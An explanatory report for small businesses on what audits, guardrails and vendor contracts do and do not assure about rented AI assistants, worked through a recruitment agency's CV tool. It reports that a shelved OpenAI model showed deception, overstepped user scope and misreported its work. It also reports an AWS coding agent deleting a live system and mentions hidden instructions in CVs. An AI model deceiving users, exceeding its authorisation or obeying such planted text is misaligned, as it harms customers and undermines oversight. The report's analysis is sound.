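The agency can at least use the peer review results. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) points readers to the AICPA's database, which lists each firm's peer review status and the date of its last review. Looking up the auditor named on the report's first page takes a few minutes. Rubbinaccio's *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2026), for the compliance software company Secureframe, examines 24,041 of these records and identifies 261 firms that do SOC 2 work. The office manager should be suspicious if the vendor's auditor isn't in the database at all. A good entry is weaker evidence about the vendor's report, since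 the review may have covered the auditor's work for other clients.

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 test in an AI product

The vendor of the agency's AI assistant may send a SOC 2 report too. For this report, an accounting firm can test whether the vendor limits access to its servers, records changes to its software and responds to alerts. These controls matter because an intruder could read every CV the agency has uploaded. But the accounting firm would not normally test whether the assistant summarises CVs accurately, treats candidates fairly or obeys instructions hidden in a CV in white text. A clean report is therefore evidence of the vendor's security, but it provides almost no evidence of how the assistant behaves.

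ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard published in December 2023, sounds closer to what the agency needs. A company that follows it has to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits and correct the problems it finds.

| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the vendor | A licensed accounting firm | A certification body |
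| What they examine | The vendor's listed controls, over several months | The vendor's system for managing AI |
| What the customer usually gets | An opinion, with each test and its result | A certificate with a short statement of scope |
| How long it lasts | It covers one past period | Three years, with yearly check-ups |
| Whether examiners measure the AI's error rate | Not normally | Not normally |

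The standard sets no maximum error rate. If the assistant's vendor decided that mistakes in 5% of CV summaries were acceptable, wrote down its reasons and monitored the rate, it could earn a certificate. The agency might disagree with that decision but would probably never learn of it, because a certificate doesn't include the vendor's risk assessment. Good management probably leads to better products on average, and a vendor that has never assessed its risks is a riskier choice than one that has, but a certificate falls well short of showing that a particular guardrail works.

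*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that AICPA published draft criteria in October 2026 with new points on AI governance, model monitoring, training data, data poisoning (planting bad examples in that data) and prompt manipulation. The comment period runs until 15 January 2027. If AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although firms can adopt them earlier. A report covering all of 2028 might not reach the agency until 2029.

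The additions are also "points of focus", which in SOC 2 are matters for vendors and auditors to consider. A vendor doesn't have to satisfy each one separately. An auditor could follow the new criteria and confirm that the vendor has a process against prompt manipulation without testing the system with a malicious CV.

A second AICPA project may go further. In October 2026, AICPA launched a certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents. According to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. An insurer that must pay when a certified agent fails would have good reason to want strict tests, though it also earns money from every customer it approves.

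### A proposal to audit the companies that build AI models

The assistant's vendor usually relies on a model trained by a larger company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine these larger companies much more deeply than anyone does now. The proposal covers "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would check companies' safety claims using confidential information, including models' internal workings, training records and staff interviews. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

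The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. There are four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- **AAL-1** matches the best third-party assessments that exist today. Auditors still depend heavily on what the company gives them and can speak mainly about particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** involves more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at how it manages risk. The proposal makes this the near-term goal for the leading companies.
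- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

A published level would solve a problem the agency has with SOC 2, where a careful report and a careless one can end with the same clean opinion. Under the proposal, findings would also lapse automatically once the conditions behind them no longer held, because AI products change so often that a conclusion may mislead people within days or weeks. By comparison, a SOC 2 report on 2025 looks the same in June 2026 whatever the vendor has changed.

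Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop around. They also want a waiting period before people move between jobs at an auditor and a company it audited, in either direction. They call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies' money, and propose a separate body to oversee auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. For SOC 2, the only equivalent outside the profession is the state boards.

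Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could win business if companies adopted its proposal. This gives them more reason than most to think that society needs more audits, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. The proposal also relies on voluntary adoption, pressure from insurers and government purchasing rules, since making audits compulsory would take a law. There are not yet enough qualified auditors, and if demand grew faster than supply, AI companies could end up with the same quick template reports that are now a problem in SOC 2 auditing, a danger the paper acknowledges.

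Even a good audit of the model's developer would address only part of the agency's problem. The company that turned the model into a CV assistant wrote the assistant's instructions, connected it to the database and set its guardrails. Most such companies don't build frontier models, so the proposed audits would not examine them. An auditor might correctly find that the model resists most hidden instructions, while the vendor has given the assistant access to every passport scan on the system.

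AI developers' current promises fall well short of the proposal in any case. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit with two staff among the paper's contributors, scored twelve AI companies' published safety frameworks, which set out how each company will manage severe risks from its models. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35% on 65 criteria, which include independent oversight and internal audit. Some frameworks will have changed in the year since. The scores also rate only what companies wrote down, so they could overstate or understate how thoroughly a company audits itself.

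## Safety features built into AI platforms

Audit reports seldom cover how an AI product behaves, so the recruitment agency depends on whatever safety features come with its CV assistant. Some are built into the model, others into the software around it, and a few are settings the agency may be able to change.

| Feature | What it does | Who controls it | What the agency can see |
|---|---|---|---|
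| Model training | Makes the model likely to refuse harmful requests | Model developer | Only the answers |
| Release tests | Look for dangerous or unreliable behaviour before launch | Model developer | A published summary, if there is one |
| Guardrails | Block some inputs, outputs or actions | The assistant's vendor, sometimes the agency | A refusal message |
| Agent permissions | Limit the records and tools the assistant can use | The vendor and the agency | A settings page |
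| Data retention | Sets how long the vendor keeps messages and whether it may train on them | The vendor, sometimes the agency | The contract and a settings page |
| Activity logs | Record what people asked for and what the assistant did | The vendor | Whatever the subscription includes |

These features overlap. If a guardrail misses a harmful request, the model may still refuse it, so the guardrail's catch rate understates the total protection. But the agency can't tell how much the other features add.

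### What platforms let their customers set

*Beyond Training* (2026), an inventory of AI platforms' safety features, describes filters at two of the largest suppliers. Google's Vertex AI, which companies use to build AI products, has adjustable filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, with five blocking thresholds. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service that checks text and images, but not audio, for harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. OpenAI publishes the categories but not the thresholds, so customers can't see how bad a message has to be before the service flags it.

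Google and OpenAI both leave some safety work to the developer who builds the product. Google documents how a developer's software should respond when Vertex AI blocks an answer. OpenAI's moderation service is separate from its models, so the developer has to send messages to it and act on the results. The agency rents a finished assistant and can't tell whether its vendor did any of this.

Safeguards can also depend on the platform that hosts the model. Google's Vertex AI adds its own filter for suspected child abuse images to the Anthropic models it offers, so a vendor that gets the same model elsewhere may have different protections.

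Data retention also depends on the product. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that some AI companies train on what customers submit, depending on the settings or subscription type. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) reports that major platforms also offer arrangements under which they keep no data or their staff can't read it. Keeping no data would have protected the Notion users whose chats intruders accessed through Fireworks, but it also leaves less to examine if the assistant does something strange.

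Because the assistant's vendor makes most of these choices, the agency has to ask it directly:

- Which filters are on before anybody changes a setting, and how strict are they?
- How long do the vendor and its suppliers keep prompts, answers and uploaded CVs, and does anyone train on them?
- Does the activity log include blocked messages and the assistant's own actions, and can the agency download it?
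- Will the vendor give notice before it switches to another model?

### Why guardrails are less predictable than ordinary cloud controls

If a temporary receptionist's account can't open passport scans, the system refuses every time, however the receptionist words the request. A guardrail, by contrast, typically estimates how likely a message is to be harmful and blocks it above some threshold. Even when it works as designed, it lets some harmful messages through and blocks some harmless ones. Engineers can usually reproduce and fix a bug in ordinary software, but no one can eliminate a guardrail's errors entirely.

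A guardrail's accuracy also depends on the customer's business. An agency that places prison officers handles CVs that mention restraint, drugs and suicide prevention, and a filter tuned for a shop's chatbot might block many of those CVs. The same filter could seem very accurate at an agency that places accountants.

Accuracy can also change when the vendor updates a model. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models as filters, including older and newer versions from the same developer. On several sets of difficult prompts, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 12.5% of harmless ones on average, down from 15.9% for GPT-5.2, but its catch rate for harmful prompts also fell, from 90.5% to 86.4%. A customer would probably notice and welcome the drop in false alarms without learning that the filter was also missing more harmful prompts.

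### Twenty harmful messages among 10,000

Suppose staff and website visitors send the agency's assistant 10,000 messages a month, and 20 of them are harmful, such as attempts to get other candidates' personal details. The guardrail catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless messages | About 100 | About 9,880 | 9,980 |

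Only about 15% of the blocked messages are harmful (18 ÷ 118). Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the guardrail when harmful messages are so rare. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the guardrail is right 99% of the time, but a guardrail that never blocked anything would be right 99.8% of the time.

The agency can't measure the guardrail's catch rate. To find the two missed messages, someone would have to read nearly 10,000 others, which would take about 27 hours a month at ten seconds each. Even if the agency identified all 20 harmful messages, stopping 18 of them would be consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 70% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval). The guardrail could therefore be missing anywhere from fewer than one to six harmful messages in an average month.

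More data would narrow the range only slowly. After a year the agency would have 240 harmful messages, and if the guardrail had stopped 216 of them, the range would be about 86% to 93%. Somebody would have had to check 120,000 messages, and if the vendor had replaced the model by then, which it might have, the earlier data would be poor evidence about the new model.

False alarms are much easier to measure than missed harmful messages. About 100 wrong blocks among 9,980 harmless messages put the true false-alarm rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. Vendors also hear far more about false alarms, because staff complain when the assistant refuses an ordinary request, while nobody complains about a harmful message that got through until the harm appears. Vendors may therefore be tempted to make their filters too lenient.

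A large vendor has enough messages to measure both. With 5,000 customers like the agency, it would receive about 100,000 harmful messages a month. If it found and labelled a random 2,000 of them, it could estimate a 90% catch rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. It would have to search about a million messages to find those 2,000, so software would need to do much of the searching.

### When the vendor may not read the messages

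Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft point out that privacy policies and contracts can stop a vendor's staff from inspecting customers' messages, even when the vendor has enough of them to check its guardrail. Staff can then see which messages the guardrail blocked, but not whether it was right to block them.

The researchers propose a second AI model that judges the guardrail's decisions. They train it on public examples with known answers, then run it on private messages that no person reads. They tested this on three freely available guardrails and 13 public data sets, each time using a data set the second model had not seen. Averaged across the data sets, the guardrails were right 58% to 69% of the time. Those figures would be a bad guide to ordinary business use, because most of the data sets focus on harmful requests and attacks.

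The best version of the second model correctly judged 84% of the weakest guardrail's decisions, compared with 58% for assuming that the guardrail was always right. For another guardrail, the second model did better than that assumption on only six to eight of the 13 data sets, depending on the version.

Some customers don't allow even software to read their messages. Faulkner and colleagues also tested a version that uses only a scrambled fingerprint of each message. It improved on the simple assumption by at most three percentage points and did slightly worse for one guardrail. The agency should still want strict privacy for its candidates' passport scans, but the vendor may then know less about how well its guardrail protects them.

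### What independent tests have found

Outside researchers avoid this problem by using messages they already know to be harmful or harmless. Waibl and colleagues, none of whom works for a guardrail vendor, collected 1,100 clearly harmful messages in 11 categories and 300 clearly harmless ones. They left out borderline cases, where guardrails presumably make the most mistakes.

For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 real incidents of AI failure, chose 68 chatbot conversations with enough of the text on record, and wrote a corrected version of each. A good guardrail should flag the originals and pass the corrected versions. The researchers work at Giskard AI, a company that tests AI systems, and warn that the collection is too small to serve as a quantitative benchmark.

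| Guardrail | Clearly harmful messages caught (2026) | Harmless messages flagged (2026) | Real failures caught (2025) | Corrected versions flagged (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.1% | 2.3% | 8 of 68 | 0 of 68 |
| Microsoft Azure's text filter | 52.9% | 1.7% | 33 of 68 | 1 of 68 |
| Lakera Guard, default setup in 2026 | 89.6% | 20.3% | 38 of 68 | 33 of 68 |

The 2026 Azure figures come from a single run, and the 2025 figures include a separate Azure detector for malicious instructions. *RealHarm* reports slightly different false alarm rates because it divides false alarms by all flagged conversations, so the table gives the counts.

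At the 2026 rates, OpenAI's service would miss about five of the agency's 20 harmful messages in a month and block about 230 good ones. Azure's filter would miss nine and block 170. Lakera Guard would miss only two, but it would block about 2,000 good messages, and staff would soon stop using the assistant.

The best guardrail in the test was Qwen3Guard, which anyone can download. It caught 94.9% of the harmful messages and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. In a more lenient mode that passes messages it labels "controversial", it would have caught only 82.3%. The assistant's vendor could choose either mode, and the agency would probably never know which one was in use.

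The averages also hide large gaps between kinds of harm. OpenAI's service caught 95% of messages about physical harm, but only 46% of those about privacy violations and 38% of those about manipulation, which includes scams and fraud. Azure's filter caught 93% of sexual content and 7% of messages about hacking. Each figure comes from 100 messages and could be off by about nine points, which is far too little to explain these gaps. OpenAI's service is weakest on privacy and fraud, which its published categories don't include. A recruitment agency is more likely than most firms to need those checks, because criminals use fake vacancies to collect personal details.

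Results for legal rules are even worse. *Poly-Guard* (2025) includes tests built from the EU's AI Act and scores guardrails from 0 to 1, where a high score requires both a good catch rate and few false alarms. Azure's filter averaged 0.002 and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails averaged 0.283. A general filter for offensive content is unlikely to recognise breaches of a particular law, so a small firm shouldn't assume that its platform's filter screens for lawful use.

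OpenAI's service caught about three-quarters of the harmful messages in the first test and about one in eight of the real failures in the second. The difference probably comes more from the tests than from the year between them. More than a third of the incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed involved false or invented information, which a filter can't detect without access to the facts. For example, an ordinary filter wouldn't flag an assistant politely telling a client that a nurse has a qualification she doesn't have. Many filters also check one message at a time, so they miss problems that develop over a conversation, and a general filter doesn't include a firm's own rules.

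General-purpose models did much better on the real failures. GPT-4o caught 61 of the 68 and wrongly flagged five corrected versions, but the researchers had helped it by providing a list of hazards drawn from the same incidents. Checking every message with a large model also costs more and takes longer.

Who runs a test also matters. Waibl and colleagues note that a guardrail vendor publishes a rival comparison in which its own products lead most categories. In the researchers' own first run, a model from the French company Mistral scored about 97%, but they suspected that it recognised the style of the test messages, some of which another Mistral model had written. After they reworded those messages, its score fell to 94%.

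### The release test that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

Model developers run their own tests before any of these guardrails apply. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company isolates models during research, tests and monitors them while its own staff use them, and protects against misuse and unintended behaviour after release. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had to pass an evaluation before staff could use it, and that both its own testers and outsiders tried to break the model's safety rules.

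Customers rarely find out when a model fails such tests. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked for without checking back. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users.

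OpenAI had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, in October. It abandoned the launch, so its tests can evidently stop a product that the company wants to sell. That decision is better evidence that OpenAI will stop unsafe releases than a policy document promising to do so. It also protected firms with no safety staff, without their having to do anything.

A cancelled launch is much weaker evidence about the models that OpenAI did release. Suppose a developer builds ten models, two of them have a serious flaw, and its tests detect each flaw half the time. The most likely result is that it shelves one flawed model and releases the other. An outsider who sees one cancelled launch can't tell whether the tests are strict, whether that model was unusually bad, or whether another model was released with a similar flaw. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists attempts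 to break its rules much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but a customer also needs to know how often those attempts still succeed.

The cancellation isn't evidence about other developers, which have their own tests and standards. OpenAI's tests also wouldn't normally cover what the assistant's vendor has built around the model. IANS also mentions OpenAI's separate disclosure that some of its agents had used government websites in the US and Australia in unintended ways.

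Customers might not have heard about GPT-6.1 Astra without the press. OpenAI's confirmation followed a Wall Street Journal report earlier the same day. Customers are just as safe if a developer delays and fixes a model without telling them, but they learn nothing about whether the developer's tests work.

### Agents inside rented software

GPT-6.1 Astra's two reported faults matter most when an assistant can act as well as answer. If the agency's vendor adds an agent that emails candidates and updates their records, the agency needs to know whether the agent stayed within its task and described its work accurately. The agency shouldn't rely on the agent's own summary for either. A useful activity log comes from the platform, which can record each action independently of the model's account.

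The agency can see some of what an embedded agent does and very little of why.

| Usually visible to the agency | Usually visible only to the vendor or its suppliers |
|---|---|
| Emails sent from the agency's accounts | The vendor's full instructions to the model |
| Changes to candidates' records | Internal requests between the software's components |
| The agent's own account of its work | Technical records of how the model ran |
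| Any log that the subscription includes | Comparable faults at other customers |

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examine how outsiders might notice AI systems acting beyond human control. They treat agents inside SaaS products as a separate case because each way of running an agent leaves different traces. They conclude that many of the most informative traces, including internal logs, belong to companies that don't publish them.

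Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts, who considered an agent's output the most reliable sign of trouble, particularly when the agent does far more than its task requires. The interviews suggest that a small firm can watch for this without access to the model. If a recruiter asks for one corrected phone number and the agent changes 400 records, the office manager can see that something is wrong. Bollinger and colleagues also describe a larger case from December 2025, in which an AWS coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They present their methods as exploratory, and nobody has yet tested them against a confirmed loss of control.

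Permissions are the agency's best defence because they work more like ordinary cloud controls. If the agent's account can't open passport scans, and the software enforces that limit outside the model, no hidden instruction in a CV can make the agent reveal them. The agency could let the agent read CVs but not delete them, and draft emails but not send them. It could also give the agent its own account so that the log separates its actions from the recruiter's. But the vendor has to offer these options, and some products may give the agent access to everything the recruiter can reach.

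Permissions can't prevent an agent from causing harm within its permitted task. For example, an agent that may update job titles can enter the wrong one 400 times. Asking a person to approve each change helps at first, but Bollinger and colleagues found that people check an agent's work less carefully as the agent proves useful. A recruiter who has approved 50 sensible changes in a morning probably won't read the next one closely. The agency could require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a record or emailing a client, and set a daily limit on the rest.

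The office manager can check the log without any technical skill. For example, they can create a fictional candidate, ask the agent to change the candidate's phone number, and look for an entry showing the time, the account, and the old and new values. If the log doesn't record this change, it probably won't record a harmful one made by mistake.

### Australia's guidance for small businesses

Small firms have some official guidance on cloud-based AI. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and the Council of Small Business Organisations Australia, which represented small firms in the process. The guidance covers leaks of private data, unreliable or manipulated answers, and weaknesses at the vendor's suppliers.

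In one of its examples, a contractor for an Australian organisation uploaded names, contact details and health records from a government programme to an AI system in early 2025. The data breach was serious enough to fall under Australia's notification rules. A guardrail against harmful messages would be unlikely to stop such an upload, because health records look like ordinary text. The guidance recommends written rules on what staff may upload, and removing personal details first. Removing those details is difficult for a recruiter who wants a CV summary, although the assistant rarely needs the candidate's name or address to write one.

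For customer-facing chatbots, the guidance recommends collecting only the data the chatbot needs and having a qualified person review legal, medical or financial answers before anyone acts on them. It also recommends choosing a reputable vendor and getting contract terms on data protection, breach notification and service availability. A small firm can compare vendors' terms even if it can't change them.

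The guidance ends with a nine-item checklist. Four items concern the firm itself:

- understanding AI's benefits and risks
- knowing what information staff can safely share
- knowing how to check the assistant's answers
- training staff

An owner can handle these with little help. The other five cover where the data goes, who owns it, whether anyone trains AI models on it, the vendor's commitment to security and what happens after an incident. For those, the owner depends largely on the vendor's documents and answers.

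No item covers how often the guardrails fail, which model the product uses or whether the vendor gives notice of changes. The guidance recommends "trusted and regularly updated" models, which is sensible because updates can fix weaknesses. It also recommends regular reviews of any process that uses AI, and a model update is a good time for one.

The advice to check answers best suits the agency's skills, because recruiters know what a good CV summary looks like. They can check a random sample of summaries rather than reread every CV. If 5% of summaries contain a serious mistake, a sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Sampling works less well for harmful messages, which made up only 0.2% of the assistant's traffic in the earlier example. A random sample of 50 messages would include one less than 10% of the time.

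## Who pays when an inherited control fails

If a guardrail fails or a platform leaks candidates' records, the vendor's standard contract usually leaves the recruitment agency with most of the cost of the investigation, the lost business and any compensation.

### Four clauses in a vendor contract

The agency may never have signed this contract, since a firm agrees to HubSpot's *General Terms* (2026) by using the product. HubSpot last changed the terms in April 2026. It announces changes in the product or by email to customers who subscribe to such updates.

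Four kinds of clause do most of the work.

| Clause | What it does | Effect on the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | The vendor refuses to promise that the product suits any particular purpose | A failure may not break the contract at all |
| Excluded losses | The vendor won't pay for lost profits or other indirect harm | Fees the agency failed to earn during an outage don't count |
| Liability cap | The vendor limits its total payout, often to a year's fees | The agency bears everything above that amount |
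| Indemnity | One side promises to pay if an outsider sues the other | The vendor may cover a few kinds of lawsuit, and the agency may owe the vendor the same |

*Mutual Limitation of Liability*, from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, describes HubSpot's liability cap as the amount "paid or payable" in the 12 months before the incident. Both sides also give up claims for lost profits and indirect losses.

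OpenAI's terms for business customers have a similar cap and require binding arbitration, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. An exception covers "gross negligence or willful misconduct", which is hard to prove without access to the vendor's internal records. ConductAtlas also quotes OpenAI as accepting "no liability" for beta services, which customers use at their own risk. A small firm that tries a beta feature may therefore have even less protection than its subscription normally gives.

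Some liability caps are not tied to fees. Under OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which cover shops that send it product listings, the company's total liability "will not exceed $1,000". The terms also exclude liability for lost profits "even if foreseeable".

That phrase goes further than the traditional rule. In the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a mill owner could not recover profits lost when a part was delivered late, because the carrier did not know the mill would stand idle without it. By contrast, a company that sells databases to recruiters knows that they can't work without their candidate records.

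Indemnities from AI vendors tend to cover copyright and similar claims. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) promise to indemnify developers against third-party claims that the AI's output infringes intellectual property, except in some cases where the customer knew or should have known of the problem. Because the agency rents a finished assistant, this indemnity would protect the assistant's vendor, and the agency would benefit only if its own contract passed the protection on. Even then, the indemnity would not cover a leaked passport scan or a nurse's invented qualification.

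In March 2025, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property, according to figures that the reference site State of AI attributes to the contract-rating company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre. These figures are second-hand and almost two years old, but they fit the advice to boards in the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026), which warns that vendors often limit or exclude indemnities for AI output, leaving the customer to pay.

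A customer can also indemnify the vendor. The exceptions to OpenAI's business cap include "a party's indemnification obligations", according to ConductAtlas. If a customer has promised to cover OpenAI against some kinds of lawsuit, the cap doesn't limit what the customer owes under that promise.

### A $120,000 loss under a $6,000 cap

Suppose the agency pays $500 a month for its database, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees. A flaw in the platform then exposes candidates' records. The agency loses $60,000 in placement fees and pays $35,000 in compensation to candidates and $25,000 to lawyers and investigators, for a total of $120,000.

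The contract excludes the lost fees and caps recovery of the rest at $6,000 (12 × $500). The agency therefore recovers at most 5% of its loss, and 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour would use up the whole payment.

With a loss this large, the cap matters far more than the exclusions, but the exclusions matter more in smaller incidents. If a two-day outage costs the agency $3,000 in placement fees and nothing else, the loss is well below the cap, but the exclusions still prevent the agency from recovering any of it.

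Suppose the vendor has 10,000 customers like the agency and all of them suffer the same loss. The total harm is $1.2 billion (10,000 × $120,000). The vendor owes at most $60 million (10,000 × $6,000), which is one year's revenue from these customers.

### How much the vendor would spend on prevention

If such a breach has a 1% chance of happening each year, it costs customers an average of $12 million a year, of which the vendor pays out $600,000. Better tenant separation that removed the risk for $2 million a year would save far more than it cost overall, but a vendor that counted only its legal liability would lose $1.4 million a year by adopting it.

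Vendors also worry about losing customers. If each customer that leaves would otherwise have stayed five more years, and 70% of its fees are profit, each departure costs the vendor $21,000 in lost profit.

| Customers who leave after the breach | Lost profit | Lost profit plus capped payouts | Average cost per year at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $60 million | $0.6 million |
| 10% | $21 million | $81 million | $0.81 million |
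| Two-thirds | $140 million | $200 million | $2 million |
| All | $210 million | $270 million | $2.7 million |

On these figures, two-thirds of the customers would have to leave before the $2 million repair paid for itself. Even if every customer left, the vendor would bear less than a quarter of the harm.

The inputs are invented, and the table leaves out potential customers who would choose a rival after reading about the breach. For a fast-growing vendor, those lost sales could easily be worth more than its existing customers. Founders and security staff may also not want to be responsible for a disaster. But moving 4,000 candidates' records to another database is tedious, so many customers would probably stay.

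Even if the cap were abolished, the vendor, with $60 million in yearly revenue, would go bankrupt long before paying the full $1.2 billion. Full liability would work properly only if the vendor also had to hold enough insurance or capital to pay.

### The cheapest person to prevent the loss

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place a loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, meaning whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take exactly the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

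If tenant separation fails, the vendor should plainly pay, because no customer could make the repair and its $2 million cost comes to $200 per customer. The agency should pay for a failure involving a former employee's account, because it can close the account in five minutes.

Responsibility for sharing settings is harder to assign, because the agency controls them but the vendor designs the menu. If 10,000 customers each paid a consultant $1,000 to check a confusing menu, they would spend $10 million, while the vendor might redesign the menu for $100,000.

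A defender of standard contracts could answer with the economist Ronald Coase's argument that two parties who can bargain easily should agree to give each job to whoever can do it more cheaply, whoever the law initially makes responsible. Customers who value a higher liability cap could pay for one, and vendors that offered good terms would win business.

That works reasonably well for a bank, but the agency can't change the contract or tell which vendor is more likely to have a breach, so it can't judge what a higher cap is worth. A generous cap might attract few customers, since hardly any small firm compares these clauses before buying.

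### Why full compensation could backfire

*Moral hazard* is people's tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. If the vendor had to reimburse every loss, the agency would have less reason to close old accounts or check who can download passport scans.

Full compensation would also raise prices. At a 1% risk, covering a $120,000 loss costs $1,200 a year per customer, compared with $60 under the cap. If the vendor passed on the difference, the subscription would rise from $6,000 to $7,140, or by 19%. If customers became careless enough to raise the risk to 1.5%, the increase would be 29%.

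The agency already bears most of that $1,200 as an uninsured risk, so the higher price would partly replace a cost it doesn't see. Many small firms would sensibly prefer a predictable extra $95 a month to a small chance of losing $120,000. The objection is stronger for a florist who uses the same database to store delivery addresses. If a breach would cost the florist $2,000, the cover is worth about $20 a year, and paying another $1,140 for it would be a bad deal. Vendors could charge according to the data each customer holds, but they would have to assess thousands of small accounts.

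The worry about carelessness applies only to losses that customers can influence. Nobody at the agency will take less care over tenant separation, because they never had any part in it. The vendor could therefore owe much more for failures in parts of the system that only it controls, and the two sides could share losses when a customer's setting contributed. Some large customers already negotiate a separate, higher liability cap for data breaches.

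Splitting losses by cause requires someone to establish the cause. If a recruitment agency's candidate records leak, the agency may suspect the platform and the vendor may suspect a stolen password, and the detailed logs usually belong to the vendor.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Candidates and clients harmed by the agency's software never agreed to the vendor's contract, and they can still bring claims against the agency. A Canadian case shows that a business may get little sympathy for blaming its software.

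Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly answered that passengers could apply for the reduction after their trip. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024), the tribunal found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot's information accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the wrong information and lost money. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It called the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable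 submission".

The award against Air Canada came to 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. In *Oh Air Canada*, the economist Joshua Gans was surprised that the airline had let such an obvious public relations problem reach a decision.

The principle that a firm is responsible for what its automated systems do is older than chatbots. Sookman, a technology lawyer, cites a 1972 US case in which an insurer had to honour a policy that its computer had renewed. *Moffatt*, the airline chatbot case, is a weak guide to liability for modern AI. A small-claims tribunal decided it, and that tribunal's rulings don't bind other courts. The airline also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Sookman later added a report that the chatbot had not been built with AI.

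Sookman thinks Air Canada might have defended itself by explaining how it had trained and tested the chatbot, since a wrong answer isn't always a negligent one. The agency would struggle to use this defence because it didn't train its assistant and would need its vendor to supply the test results. Air Canada doesn't appear to have relied on a website disclaimer, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a warning about possible mistakes would have protected the airline.

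### Suing the vendor as the employer's agent

A US case tests whether the person harmed can sue the vendor directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. US discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent.

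Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the case in federal court in California, let that argument go ahead in July 2024. She reasoned that the software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that the claim of intentional discrimination failed. The remaining claims are of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to.

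*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that, under the judge's reasoning, Workday could be responsible for what its own AI recommends but not for criteria that an employer chose. For example, if an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the company that sells the spreadsheet software isn't the employer's agent.

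The case has moved a long way since then, though no court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lin provisionally lets applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide age claim |
| May 2026 | The court refuses to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, and lets it keep its bias tests of one tool confidential |
| June 2026 | Lin allows claims under California's discrimination law |
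| July 2026 | Lin refuses Workday an early appeal on the age claim |
| 10 November 2026 | Workday opposes wider class claims and asks Lin to break up the age group |
| 9 March 2027 | Hearing on both requests |

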